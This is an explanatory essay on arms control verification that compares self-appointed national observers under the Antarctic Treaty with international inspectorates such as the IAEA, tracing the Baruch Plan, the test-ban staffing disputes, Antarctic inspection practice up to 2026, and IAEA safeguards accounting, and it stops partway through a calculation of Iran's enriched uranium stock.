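# National Observers and International Inspectorates in Arms Control Verification

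## The two designs and where they came from

Arms control verification means checking whether states comply with treaties that limit or ban weapons. Governments have organized it in two main ways. Under some treaties each state sends its own observers to inspect the others, while under others the inspectors work for an international organization and report to it. The clearest case of the first design is the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which keeps the continent free of military activity. The best-known cases of the second are the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civilian nuclear material stays out of weapons, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). An international agreement on AI would have to use one of these designs or combine them.

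Verification usually starts with a declaration, a state's formal account of the number, type and location of the items a treaty covers. In an on-site inspection, inspectors compare the declaration with what they find. In a 1999 article in *Disarmament Forum*, a journal of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), former IAEA official Rich Hooper likens the inspector to a financial auditor. The operator of a nuclear plant keeps the books, the state reports on them, and the inspector checks the reports independently. The comparison also explains a weakness, since an auditor can vouch that the accounts are correct, but a state that has built a secret second plant will have left it out of them.

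Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, described the limit more generally in the same issue. An inspection can confirm that nothing irregular appears to be happening at one place and time, but it can't show on its own that a whole country is complying. Somebody therefore has to combine the inspection reports with other evidence and decide whether the state has kept its obligations. This formal judgement is called a compliance finding, and people other than the inspectors often make it.

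### Five questions inside one

Treaties settle at least five separate questions about who inspects, and they can settle each one differently. The table shows the answers for each of the two designs in its pure form. A national observer is an inspector whom one state names, normally from among its own nationals, and who reports to that state. An international inspectorate is a permanent body of inspectors who work for an international organization and answer to it.

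| Question | National observer | International inspectorate |
|---|---|---|
| Who names the inspector? | One state | The organization, which hires the inspector |
| Who pays and provides transport? | The state that sends the observer | The organization, from its members' contributions |
| Who chooses the site? | The state that sends the observer | The organization, under treaty rules |
| Who owns the report? | The state that sends the observer | The organization |
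| Who judges compliance? | Each state for itself | A committee of member states |

Hardly any treaty matches one column in every row. On the first row, ElBaradei notes that inspected states usually have a role in designation, the formal naming of a person as an inspector, so an international organization is not entirely free to choose whom it sends. On the third row, Andemicael points out in *Effective WMD Verification* that the IAEA's Director General can start a special inspection, while at the OPCW only a member state can ask for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a site in another state that it suspects. Some treaties use reciprocal inspection, in which the parties send national teams to inspect each other under agreed quotas and procedures. Others have mixed systems, which combine national and international elements in naming, sending or supervising inspectors.

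The last row involves two parts of an international organization that outsiders easily confuse. The secretariat is its permanent staff, including the inspectors. The governing body is the committee of member states that decides what the inspectors' findings mean and what should follow from them, so governments make these decisions even though an inspector may owe nothing to any government. The Canadian Government's *Systems Study of an International Verification Organization on Chemical Weapons* (1987), written for the negotiations that led to the chemical weapons ban, tried to work out what such a secretariat would do. Diplomats had written so little about the secretariat that the study often had to infer its duties from those they had proposed for the committee.

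### Three yardsticks

The designs can be compared on credibility, meaning whether a sceptical third state with no stake in the quarrel would believe the report. ElBaradei argued that inspectors loyal to an impartial international organization can create more confidence than unilateral, bilateral or regional checks. He was speaking for his own agency, and he presented this as something states recognise, not as a result he had tested. He added that the confidence is well founded only if the inspectors are effective and treat all parties alike. However, by his own account, states accept inspection partly to demonstrate their compliance, and a clean report from a rival's observer may be quite persuasive because that observer had every reason to look for trouble.

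Capacity covers people, skills, money and reach. The Canadian study listed the skills that inspectors would need and raised the questions of where they would come from, what careers they could expect and how they would keep their scientific standing. It found the resources much harder to estimate, and concluded that a proper estimate would require trial inspections. Even established organizations run short of resources. According to Chayes (2006), in *Security in an Age of Anxiety*, they can't afford their own satellites and have to buy time on other people's, so a state that learns when the satellite passes overhead can stop the forbidden activity until it has gone.

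The third yardstick is politicization, which means choosing targets, staff, findings or consequences for reasons other than the evidence. Both designs are open to it, since a government can send its observers to embarrass a rival and a committee can vote along alliance lines.

### The Baruch Plan

The United States proposed a very strong version of the international design less than a year after Hiroshima. In March 1946, a government committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal recommended that a global authority manage the parts of the nuclear fuel cycle relevant to weapons, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's summary of the committee's report. Bernard Baruch presented a plan based on that report to the United Nations on 14 June.

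Baruch's speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), called for an International Atomic Development Authority with powers well beyond inspection. It would own or manage all atomic activity potentially dangerous to world security, license and inspect the rest, and have the sole right to do research on atomic explosives. These powers were partly meant to make inspection easier. If only the Authority may lawfully run a dangerous plant, the existence of any other such plant is a warning, and inspectors don't have to work out what it is for. Baruch also wanted the Authority to do research because he thought inspectors who were not at the forefront of the field would fail to recognise misuse.

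Baruch said only that the Authority should recruit its staff for proven competence and, as far as possible, internationally. He was much more definite about judging and punishing violations. Under the UN Charter, each of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto a penalty, and Baruch wanted no such veto to protect states that broke their atomic agreements.

The Soviet Union replied within days. A US diplomatic telegram signed by Smith (1946) reports that its representative, Andrei Gromyko, proposed an agreement to ban the production and use of atomic weapons and to destroy existing stocks. Much of the disagreement was over the order of these steps, since under Baruch's plan the United States would stop making bombs only once the control system was working. According to TIME's *World Test Ban Chronology*, the General Assembly adopted the American plan and the Soviet Union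 refused it. The refusal was not necessarily a judgment on international inspectors, since documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* suggest that Stalin and his foreign minister Molotov were not convinced that any agreement was possible, or even desirable.

### Whose citizens at the control posts?

The nuclear test-ban talks of 1958 to 1963 went into far more detail. According to the National Security Archive, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union sponsored a conference of scientists in Geneva in the summer of 1958, before the diplomats met, on how to monitor a ban. The scientists recommended a worldwide network of control posts, with inspections wherever the network detected something it could not distinguish from a nuclear explosion, according to the CIA's *Policing Nuclear Test Ban*. The network would need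 160 to 170 posts on land, each with about thirty specialists. The diplomats then had to decide which countries the specialists would come from.

Jacobson and Stein (1966), in *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*, traced the argument through the conference records. The West first asked for 61 people at each post: 32 technical staff, none from the host country; 8 communications staff, whom the organization would recruit internationally; and 21 support staff, who could be locals. The whole network would have needed roughly 10,000 people, while the UN Secretariat then had somewhat more than 4,000.

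The Soviet draft of December 1958 would have staffed each post with up to thirty specialists, all citizens of the host country, and one or two control officers from the other side. These officers would seal the instruments, watch whenever anyone removed data, countersign the reports and record any dissent. Semyon Tsarapkin, the Soviet delegate, explained the idea as "you" controlling "us" and "us" controlling "you". Jacobson and Stein thought it came close to a plan for legalising certain kinds of national intelligence work by mutual consent. They contrasted this "reciprocal" approach with the "impartial" one the West favoured.

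Each side had a serious objection to the other's formula. The West argued that if a violation were suspected, local staff would be torn between their country and the organization, and nobody could count on them to choose the organization. The Soviet government pointed out that Westerners held most posts in the existing international secretariats, and asked what guarantee it had that Soviet citizens would get important ones. Tsarapkin also exploited an inconsistency on the Western side. While American diplomats in Geneva were insisting that only an international staff could prevent tampering with the instruments, a panel of American scientists was recommending large numbers of unstaffed stations, which made sense only if engineers could make the instruments tamperproof.

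The two sides nevertheless moved much closer together. By March 1959 the Soviet Union would accept four or five foreign controllers at a post, and in May the West conceded that some host nationals could serve. In July the West proposed that each staff be one third Soviet, one third American and British, and one third from other parties to the treaty. The two sides then argued mainly about who would fill the last third. On a staff of thirty, an Administrator who filled the last ten places from Western allies would give the West twenty people to the Soviet Union's ten. So in December 1959 the Soviet Union accepted the thirds on condition that the last one be split equally among Western allies, Soviet allies and uncommitted countries, which would have left three or four neutral specialists at a typical post. The West objected that countries change their alignments and that the Administrator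 needed some discretion. In June 1960 Britain offered to balance the interests of the two sides equally, which was close to what the Soviet Union wanted. By the end of the year they had still not settled the matter, nor had they agreed whether the head of a post must be, or must not be, a citizen of the host country.

The proposals for teams that would travel to suspicious sites followed a different pattern. In May 1960 the Western powers proposed that Westerners should inspect in the Soviet Union and Soviet citizens in the West, which amounted to reciprocal inspection. The Soviet Union preferred teams drawn half from each side. Judging by these proposals, the West cared most about keeping the inspected country's own citizens off the teams. Neutral staff seem to have been one way to do this, and inspectors from the rival side were another.

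### The three-headed administration

The underlying issue in the staffing dispute was who would direct the inspectors and judge what they found. The draft treaty provided for a Control Commission of member states to govern the system and a single Administrator to run it. In January 1959 the Soviet Union listed seven kinds of decision that it said should need the consent of all three nuclear powers, including sending out an inspection team, accusing a state of a violation, and setting the budget. Later bargaining shortened the list considerably, but the West made concessions in return. The Soviet Union dropped its demand for a veto over accusations after the West agreed that the Control Organization itself would not make any. In April 1961 the West gave each of the three powers a veto over the size of the annual budget.

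By then Tsarapkin had reopened the question of the Administrator. On 21 March 1961 he proposed replacing the office with a council of three, one each for the Soviet bloc, the Western allies and the neutral states, who would "act in agreement". He would not say whether that meant unanimity. His main evidence against a single executive was the conduct of the UN Secretary-General, Dag Hammarskjöld, during the crisis in the Congo. The Western powers feared that a council of three would be unable to act, and that any compromise on it would be repeated at the UN.

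I think this dispute contributed less to the failure of the talks than its prominence in the record suggests, because Jacobson and Stein judge that by mid-1960 the control organization was no longer the main obstacle to a treaty.

Why the Soviet Union changed course in March 1961 is unclear. It may have wanted to block the talks, since it must already have been well into preparing its next series of nuclear tests, but it had also long and consistently disliked the idea of a strong single executive. On 30 August the United States offered to let any seven of the Commission's eleven members dismiss the Administrator. That evening the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing. TIME's *Foreign Relations Ho Hum* reported that the treaty the Soviet Union proposed in November had four paragraphs and no provision for inspection.

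The remaining dispute was over the number of inspections. In *Memorandum From the Deputy Director of the U.S. Disarmament Administration*, Gullion told the Secretary of State that the American delegation's instructions of March 1961 had set a ceiling of 20 on-site inspections, over the objections of staff at the US Atomic Energy Commission, who wanted no upper limit. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered two or three a year, which the official history of ACDA, the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, calls a political concession. The United States lowered its demand to seven but went no further. Chayes believes that the world might have had a complete test ban if the United States had settled for fewer. The treaty of 1963 instead banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It left out underground tests, for which the West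 had wanted inspectors, and there was no treaty against all tests until 1996.

The same powers had meanwhile agreed on inspection in Antarctica, where the United States wanted a right to inspect that no other state could block.

### From two parties to many

Chayes, a law professor and former Under Secretary of the US Air Force, describes how, for most of the Cold War, each side in a bilateral agreement did its own checking, mainly by satellite, and drew its own conclusions. On-site inspection began only near the end of the Cold War. As treaties with many members replaced bilateral ones, outside organizations such as the IAEA and the OPCW took over verification.

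The change came partly because few states could afford to watch every other member of a worldwide treaty themselves. But Chayes observes that it also gave states something new to distrust. A government that relies on an international organization instead of its own satellites still has to worry about what the other side is hiding, and also about whether the organization is objective and competent. Tsarapkin had raised much the same worry about international secretariats in 1959. Chayes does not think such doubts are a reason to give up on inspection. She would ask of any imperfect system whether a country is more secure with it or without it, and she thought the benefits to the United States of accepting intrusive inspection far outweighed the losses.

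## The Antarctic Treaty: states that name their own observers

Twelve countries signed the Antarctic Treaty in Washington on 1 December 1959. They included the United States, the Soviet Union and seven states that claimed parts of the continent. The claims of Argentina, Chile and the United Kingdom overlapped. The treaty applies south of 60 degrees south. Article I reserves the area for peaceful purposes and bans "any measures of a military nature", Article V bans nuclear explosions and the dumping of radioactive waste, and Article IV freezes the territorial claims for as long as the treaty lasts. Article VII lets the parties check on one another, using only national observers.

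### What Article VII allows

The right to inspect belongs to the Consultative Parties, the states with a vote at the treaty's annual meeting. Article VII, reproduced in the United Kingdom's *Antarctic Treaty Act 1967*, allows each of them to designate observers from among its own nationals. It sends their names to the other Consultative Parties and tells them when an appointment ends. Article VII requires no further steps and gives states no right to object to another state's observer.

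An observer has "complete freedom of access at any time to any or all areas of ...". All stations, installations and equipment are open to inspection, and the treaty sets no quota on visits, unlike US-Russian treaties. Any Consultative Party may also observe from the air. The main limit is that ships and aircraft are open to inspection only where they load or unload cargo or people in Antarctica, so the article doesn't seem to let an observer board a vessel working at sea.

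Article VII does not provide a budget, staff or schedule for inspections, so a state that wants to inspect has to find the people, transport and money itself. Only Consultative Parties can inspect. A country becomes one by conducting substantial scientific research in Antarctica and getting the existing Consultative Parties to agree. Canada, Belarus and Türkiye all asked for this status at the annual meeting in Hiroshima in May 2026, but there was no consensus on any of them, according to the *Host Country Communiqué* (2026) from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. All three are bound by the treaty but cannot send observers to check that other states comply with it.

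### Why the United States wanted to inspect alone

The treaty does not require states to inspect together and has no provision for neutral teams. William Muntean, a former State Department official who led the US inspection of 2020, explains why in *Antarctic Monitoring Tools in Action*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies. The United States had run into difficulties with joint inspections during the Korean War, so in the Antarctic negotiations it insisted on the right to inspect alone.

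Muntean does not describe the difficulties, but he probably means those with inspections under the Korean armistice of July 1953. The armistice text, reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database, provided for a Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission with its own inspection teams. The UN side chose two of the commission's members, Sweden and Switzerland, and the North Korean and Chinese side chose the other two, Poland and Czechoslovakia. Such a body is formally neutral, but its two halves can easily disagree about where to look and what they have found, and neither can outvote the other. Almost fifty years later the commission had "little more than a nominal existence", according to the Nautilus Institute's *Ending Korean Armistice Agreement*.

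The Soviet Union was demanding a veto over inspection teams in the test-ban talks, which threatened a similar deadlock. Article VII avoids this problem because an inspecting state names its own observers and needs no other state's approval.

The United States also wanted to keep the United Nations out of Antarctica, although India had proposed involving it. According to *One century of US policy toward Antarctica* (Muntean, 2025), a 1959 presidential policy paper warned that UN involvement could lead to "political maneuvering", with decisions that reflected quarrels elsewhere in the world. The warning was not specifically about inspectors, but an international inspectorate needs an organization to employ it, and the UN was the most obvious candidate.

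Herman Phleger, the chief American negotiator, hoped the Antarctic Treaty would make it easier to reach agreements with the Soviet Union on nuclear testing, surprise attack and general disarmament. He told the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations that the inspection provisions would protect the parties against violations and would also be "a valuable source of practical experience" in how international inspection works. The Senate approved the treaty by 66 votes to 21. Muntean reports that its opponents doubted the Soviet Union could be trusted to keep it, and resented that the United States had not claimed any territory.

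The Joint Chiefs of Staff had been uneasy about inviting the Soviet Union at all, but the Soviet Union already had stations on the continent, and leaving it out of the talks would not have removed them. Its acceptance of Article VII was somewhat surprising because, as Press and McGee (2026) point out in *Transparency and the Importance of Mutual Assurance in the Antarctic Treaty System*, on-site inspection of national facilities was a sticking point for Moscow throughout this period. They regard Article VII as a precedent for the inspections in later arms control treaties. The precedent may have been relatively easy to set, since a state reveals much less by opening a research station than by opening a missile base.

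New Zealand completed the first inspection in 1963, at two American stations, McMurdo and the South Pole. The United States followed in 1964 with a tour that included two Soviet stations, and President Johnson reported the results to Congress. According to the Federation of American Scientists, American teams also inspected in seven other years between 1971 and 1989, and all the American inspections included Soviet facilities.

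### The American inspection of 2020

Muntean describes the 2020 inspection in some detail, though he is describing his own work. The team included national security specialists from the State Department and the Coast Guard, and experts on polar operations and the environment from the National Science Foundation and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. Any team member could collect information on any subject. Before leaving, the team looked up the sites in public sources and in the Electronic Information Exchange System (EIES), the database in which the treaty's members are supposed to declare their activities.

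In December 2019 the United States sent the other parties the inspectors' names and agencies, but did not say where they would go or what they were interested in. Staff at the three stations on the route learned of the visit about 36 hours before the team reached the first station. The treaty doesn't require this warning. CSIS calls it a customary courtesy, which limits the disruption to a station's work and the risk of a transport emergency.

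The team visited five sites around the Ross Sea:

- Jang Bogo, a South Korean station that had opened in 2014
- Mario Zucchelli, an Italian station
- a runway that Italy was building near Mario Zucchelli
- a station that China was building on Inexpressible Island, which it later named Qinling
- Antarctic Specially Protected Area 161, which has protected status for environmental reasons

Several of the reasons for this choice had little to do with arms control. Aircraft bound for McMurdo, 200 miles away, sometimes have to turn back to New Zealand because of the weather, and the unfinished Italian runway might give them somewhere else to land. An inspectorate without flights of its own would probably not have chosen to inspect it. The Americans also worried that an emergency at one of the newer stations would draw on McMurdo's resources, and this became the main concern in their report. New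 Zealand claims this part of Antarctica, and the team went there without telling it, to emphasize that no territorial claim can prevent an inspection.

The inspectors had access to every part of all three stations and found no weapons, military equipment or explosives. The Italian and South Korean stations had military personnel, which the treaty permits as long as they are supporting science or another peaceful purpose. The inspectors reported no violations of the provisions on peaceful use. They urged China to communicate more with its Italian and South Korean neighbours and to submit the final environmental evaluation of its new station. China submitted the evaluation in October 2021. The United States gave the inspectors' report to the other parties and published it.

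According to the Australian Antarctic Program, an Australian team had inspected two of the same sites shortly before, on 5 January 2020. These were the first inspections of Jang Bogo, a South Korean station, and of the Chinese building site on Inexpressible Island. Two allied governments therefore inspected both sites in a single season. A second opinion has some value, particularly on a Chinese station, but no one had decided that these sites needed two visits, because no one is in a position to make that decision under this system.

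### The inspection of January 2026

The United States did not inspect again until January 2026, six years later, when an American team made an unannounced tour of Australian, Chinese, Indian and Russian stations in the Larsemann Hills region of East Antarctica. *The United States Staying the Course in Antarctica* (Muntean, 2026) says the purpose was to answer questions about potential threats to American national security. It quotes a State Department statement that mentions the bans on military activity and mining, and the rules on running stations safely.

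The American team's route included China's Zhongshan station. Alexander Gray, a former White House national security official, told the newsletter China Decoded that the administration believed China was militarizing bases in Antarctica and had undeclared military personnel there, but he offered no evidence.

The most detailed description of the visit comes from one of the inspected states. *Инспекция из США ознакомилась с работой антарктической станции Прогресс*, a report by the Russian news agency TASS, gives the account of the institute that runs Russia's Progress station. Five observers, led by a senior State Department official for Antarctica, arrived by helicopter from Australia's Davis station and stayed for just over three hours. They saw laboratories, the radio room, living quarters, and the power, water and waste systems. They also asked about the overland convoys to Vostok, a Russian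 station in the interior, and about a large new building where staff spend the winter. They then flew to Bharati, the Indian station nearby. The institute said the visit was friendly and had confirmed that Russia's work at Progress met international requirements.

The institute drew that last conclusion, and the inspectors may have put it differently. Even the country with the largest presence in Antarctica reached a Russian station by way of an Australian base, which it also inspected on that trip. The right to arrive unannounced is less useful to a state that needs another country's landing site to get there.

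The American report went to the annual meeting in Hiroshima that May. The host government's communiqué says in one sentence that the parties "welcomed" the report, and does not mention any joint judgment about the stations.

### Who inspects, and where

Sources disagree on how many inspections the United States has carried out. A CSIS paper, citing the treaty's Secretariat, gives a total of 60 inspections up to February 2020, including 17 by the United States. But the State Department, in an announcement that HSToday carried, called the 2020 inspection the country's fifteenth. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New Actions to Ensure Environmental Protections* (2024) also gives 15, and Muntean, whose CSIS paper gave 17, called the January 2026 inspection the 16th.

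The official American figures agree with one another. The higher figure may include visits that the State Department leaves out. CSIS counts two American inspections since 2013, one without any national security officials, whereas the State Department described the 2020 inspection as the first since 2012. Some sources also count sites where others count trips. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, reports 11 on-site inspections for the 2019–20 season, the sum of Australia's six sites and the Americans' five. The total of 60 leaves out Australia's inspection of December 2023 and the American one of 2026, so the same counting method gives at least 62.

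The distribution is clearer than the total. The figures below are from CSIS, except for Australia's, which is its own.

| State | Inspections | Where and with whom |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 17 by 2020 (15 on the official count) | Widely spread; Soviet facilities on every inspection up to 1989 |
| Australia | 12 by 2023 | East Antarctica, and also the Ross Sea and Peninsula regions outside its claim |
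| United Kingdom | 8, covering 138 sites | Only two outside its claim; seven joint |
| Argentina and Chile | 6 | All within the areas they claim |
| Russia | 2 | Both jointly with the United States, in 2012 |
| China | 2 | In 1990 and 2015 |

More states carry out inspections than used to. Only 12 did so in the treaty's first three decades, compared with 22 in the next three. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Antarctic Treaty* lists 23 of the 29 states with the right to inspect as having taken part by 2015, but many of them have done so only once, usually as another state's partner.

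Claimant states, with Australia the main exception, mostly inspect the land they claim. CSIS suggests they do so because they have transport there, know the region and want to see what other countries are doing in "their" area. Coverage therefore depends on where the active inspecting states have ships, aircraft and interests, and observers hardly ever visit some stations.

In 2016 and 2017, a group of governments reviewed how inspections worked, at the request of the annual Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting. The Netherlands, South Korea and the United States collected answers from nine governments, including the United States, and from a coalition of environmental organizations. The meeting's *Report of the Intersessional Contact Group on Inspections in Antarctica* (2017) lists more than thirty facilities that nobody had inspected since 1998. Many were small summer camps, and some had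 been out of use for years, but at least five operated all year round. Argentina's Belgrano II was last inspected in 1982, and there was no record of any inspection of Russia's Progress, which opened in 1989. China's Kunlun, high on the inland ice, was also on the list.

Governments have since filled some of the gaps. In January 2020, Australia's observers made the first ground inspection of Russia's Molodezhnaya station since 1983, although an Australian aircraft had flown over it in 2010. In December 2023, they inspected France's Dumont d'Urville station, which had last been inspected in 1995.

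Not every state thinks inspections should aim for complete coverage. Australia told the contact group that it made sense to focus limited resources on major facilities, and France argued that the lack of a previous inspection couldn't be the first criterion for choosing a site. According to CSIS's *What Can the United States Do to Counter Growing Chinese and Russian Influence in Antarctica?*, there are around 80 stations, many of them tiny. Still, a state that runs a neglected station can guess that the chance of an inspection in any given year is very low.

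The reason is mainly cost. France cited the expense of ships and aircraft and the difficulty of finding officials with the time to go. Press and McGee also blame logistics for some facilities never having been inspected. They recommend more aerial observation, which would also help states without large polar fleets. CSIS wants the United States to inspect every three to five years, which would improve on recent practice but is still a long interval for a system that relies on surprise.

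### Inspecting together

States have increasingly shared the burden of inspections by carrying them out jointly. The contact group heard that a joint team can divide the costs and bring more languages and skills, and South Africa thought it could also make an inspection more objective. Argentina wanted each country to supply a fair share of the team, and was less keen on inspections run entirely by one country with a guest from another. Germany wanted no more than three countries per team, for practical reasons. The United States wanted to remain free to inspect alone and opposed any official policy in favour of joint inspections, while the United Kingdom and Norway stressed that each state could decide whether to take part.

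The United States had nevertheless tried the opposite approach with Russia. In January 2012, the U.S. State Department (2012) announced a joint inspection from 23 to 28 January, led by the State Department and the Russian foreign ministry with support from both countries' Antarctic programmes. It was the first joint inspection for either country. They carried out a second in December, during what CSIS calls the "reset" in their relations. CSIS records no other Russian inspections.

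A third country should find it very hard to dismiss a finding that Americans and Russians both sign, but a joint team may avoid certain places. The contact group's tables show that in 2012 the two countries inspected China's Zhongshan and India's Bharati but not Russia's Progress station in the same area, which stayed on the list of facilities that nobody had inspected. The State Department had announced in advance that the team would inspect "foreign stations", which presumably meant foreign to both countries. In 2026 the Americans returned without the Russians and visited all three stations.

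### What happens to a report

The inspecting state writes the report, presents it at the annual meeting and normally publishes it. The other parties discuss the report, and the formal process ends with their discussion. Argentina told the contact group that a recommendation in such a report is, strictly speaking, "only the opinion of a particular Party" and not that of the meeting. The United States added that the inspected state may have limited resources, or may think that the people who run a station know better than the inspectors.

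Some governments had already tried to change this. At the 2014 annual meeting in Brasilia, nine countries led by the United Kingdom presented an analysis of ten years of inspection reports, which covered more than 50 stations. By then inspections were mostly about the environment, following the adoption of a protocol on environmental protection in 1991. The analysis led to modest proposals, such as installing fire alarms and sharing power supplies and internet connections. According to *Failing to learn from inspections* (2015), an editorial in the journal *Antarctic Science*, almost all of them failed to win unanimous support. Some parties objected to the implication that inspected states should report on how they had responded to criticism. They argued that this would make the recommendations more than advisory, and that compulsory reporting would infringe their sovereignty. The meeting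 agreed on little besides a searchable archive of the reports.

Most of the governments that answered the contact group's questions wanted some way to follow up. France and the United Kingdom suggested inviting inspected states to report on their progress after two or three years. Norway drew a distinction that seems more important, between ordinary recommendations and actual breaches of the treaty, and thought a formal review could be useful for breaches. The group ended by recommending that the annual meeting discuss how inspected states "may wish to respond".

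Article 14(2)(b) of the environmental protocol goes further by allowing the annual meeting itself to designate observers and send them out under procedures that it would lay down. These would be collective observers, close to a small international inspectorate. France told the group that the meeting had never used this power, and that using it could help to identify the right targets and encourage more states to take part. The group recommended only that the meeting discuss the idea. It is unsurprising that little had come of it by 2017, because the annual meeting works by consensus and any Consultative Party that disliked the procedures could hold them up, including one whose stations the observers might visit. The power also comes from the environmental protocol, so states that wanted a collective check on military activity would need a different mechanism.

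The treaty has a small secretariat in Buenos Aires but, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative notes, no body that oversees how states carry out their obligations. Disputes can go to negotiation, arbitration or the International Court of Justice. If an observer found a missile, there would be no committee to rule on compliance or vote down a finding. The inspecting state would publish its evidence and each government would make up its own mind. This suits a violation that anyone can recognise in a photograph, but it works badly for a visible problem such as a leaking fuel tank, because nobody can make the owner repair it.

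### Missing declarations

Besides providing for inspections, Article VII requires each party to give advance notice of its expeditions, its stations, and any military personnel or equipment it intends to bring. For a long time governments gave this notice through diplomatic notes. In 2012 they agreed to use the Electronic Information Exchange System (EIES) and to declare additional items, such as research rockets.

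CSIS reports that by the 2023 annual meeting, only 10 of the 29 Consultative Parties had submitted an annual report for every one of the previous ten years. The number submitting had fallen by 20 percent over that period, and the reports were usually incomplete. China filed nothing between 2017 and 2022, when it was building on Inexpressible Island, but has since resumed reporting. Hardly any party reports its military personnel and equipment, the category that matters most for arms control.

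This weakens the inspections too. Soldiers in Antarctica may lawfully drive tractors and fly aircraft, so an observer who meets a few of them at a station learns little. If the state had declared four soldiers and the observer counted twelve, the observer would have reason to ask why, but without a declaration there is no figure to check the count against.

Notification is also much cheaper than travel, and it covers stations that observers rarely reach. CSIS recommends that the Secretariat publish a yearly account of who has and hasn't reported. The Hiroshima meeting adopted only a resolution urging governments to "redouble efforts" to use the database.

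### Sixty years without a declared violation

No inspecting state appears to have declared a breach of the ban on military activity since inspections began. States may have complied, or observers may have been unable to detect violations or too polite to report them.

The officials who planned the first American inspection did not want surprise visits to disrupt the harmony that the treaty was supposed to preserve. Dean Rusk, the Secretary of State, instructed the team to bear in mind constantly that all the states active in Antarctica had been "both friendly and cooperative with the United States" there, and that American policy was to preserve and enhance this situation. An observer with those instructions might well have given an ambiguous piece of equipment the benefit of the doubt. Phleger's hopes for further treaties were another reason for leniency, since a dispute over a Soviet station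 would have made inspection less appealing.

However, inspectors are unlikely to have hidden a serious violation out of courtesy. American teams visited Soviet stations on every inspection they made during the Cold War, and 21 US senators had voted against the treaty, some because they expected the Soviet Union to cheat. New Zealand, Australia, Britain and others inspected independently and published their own reports, so several governments would have had to keep quiet separately, for decades, to hide a clear violation.

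Whether observers could have detected a violation depends on its size. In the 1950s the main fear was that a superpower would install ballistic missiles. A missile site needs heavy construction and regular supply ships, and a team with free access to the whole station would be very likely to notice it, even with 36 hours' warning. For installations this large, the clean record is good evidence that states have complied, at least at the stations observers have visited.

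The current worry is dual-use equipment, which has both civilian and military applications. CSIS mentions telescopes, submarine cables and the ground equipment for satellite navigation systems, including the American, Russian, Chinese and European ones. An observer can photograph an antenna and ask what it is for, but can rarely tell by looking at it who else receives the data. Press and McGee acknowledge that academics and think tanks have criticized the inspections on these grounds, though they leave the argument aside. Here the lack of declared violations is weak evidence either way. More frequent visits would not help much, because the observers already have all the access they could ask for but lack the technical means to find out what the equipment does and an agreed view of which uses would break the treaty.

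The accusations that people do make have come from outside the inspection system. One is Gray's claim about Chinese personnel. Another comes from the chair of a US Senate committee, who has called Russian surveys for oil and gas a violation. The Daily Maverick, a South African newspaper, reports that Russia's state mineral explorer has led such surveys since the environmental protocol came into force in 1998. The surveys extend into the Southern Ocean and are based at the harbour in Cape Town, where Article VII gives observers no right to inspect ships.

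## The IAEA: permanent inspectors and a political board

An Antarctic observer works for the government that chose the site to inspect, and every other government judges the report for itself. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which opened in Vienna in 1957, gives these jobs to different people. Its own inspectors collect the evidence, and the rest of the secretariat draws technical conclusions from it. The Board of Governors, a committee of 35 member states, then decides whether a state has broken its obligations.

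The inspectors' work is part of safeguards, the Agency's system of declarations, measurement and inspection for nuclear material. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 recognises five nuclear powers and requires all other members to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. By the IAEA's count, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force in June 2025.

### From the operator's books to the Board

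The state begins by describing each of its nuclear plants to the Agency, and inspectors visit to check that the building matches the description. The operator keeps accounts of all the nuclear material that enters or leaves the plant, and the national authorities send reports based on these accounts to Vienna. About once a year the operator also takes a full inventory. Inspectors use it to work out a figure called material unaccounted for:

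*material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock*

The difference between the amount of nuclear material on record and the amount found should be zero in a store of finished fuel rods. It hardly ever is in a plant that handles uranium as a gas or powder, because some material sticks to the pipes and no instrument is perfectly accurate. The inspectors then have to judge whether measurement error could explain the difference.

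Inspectors check the operator's figures for themselves. They count and weigh a random selection of items, and use radiation detectors to check the uranium's enrichment, which is the share that is the fissile isotope uranium-235. They send samples to the Agency's laboratories near Vienna. They also wipe surfaces with cotton cloths to pick up microscopic particles, because a particle with an enrichment that the state never declared can point to undeclared work. Before leaving, they seal containers and set up cameras so that at the next visit they can tell whether anyone has moved the material. Inspectors call this unbroken record "continuity of knowledge", and if they lose it, they have to measure everything again.

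Analysts in Vienna compare these results with satellite images, trade records and information from governments, and the secretariat draws a conclusion about each state every year. When there is evidence of a breach, Article XII.C of the Agency's Statute requires the inspectors to report it to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. The Board must call on the state to remedy the breach and report it to the Agency's members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly.

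Under Article 19 of the standard safeguards agreement, the Board can also report a state without proof of wrongdoing if the Agency cannot verify that no material has been diverted to weapons. A state that keeps inspectors out therefore can't defend itself simply by pointing out that they have found nothing.

The outgoing Board picks 13 of the next Board's 35 members, mainly for their advanced nuclear technology, and the General Conference of all member states elects the other 22. Most decisions need only a majority of the votes cast, excluding abstentions, and no state has a veto. The Board can therefore find against a state even when that state's allies object, whereas any Consultative Party can block a decision at the Antarctic Treaty meeting.

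### The significant quantity

The Agency defined in advance how much missing nuclear material is too much. Otherwise the Board's members could argue about it indefinitely in each case. The threshold, called the significant quantity, is the approximate amount of material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive can't be ruled out. For plutonium, it is 8 kg. For highly enriched uranium, which is enriched to 20 percent or more, it is the amount that contains 25 kg of uranium-235. For uranium of lower enrichment, which needs much more processing, it is the amount that contains 75 kg of uranium-235.

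Iran's stock shows how the conversion works. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a report of June 2026 by the Director General, Rafael Grossi, estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 percent on 13 June 2025. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of it. The uranium was in the form of a gas, uranium hexafluoride, but these weights leave out the fluorine, so the calculation has only two steps:

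- 432.9 kg × 0.60 = 259.7 kg of uranium-235
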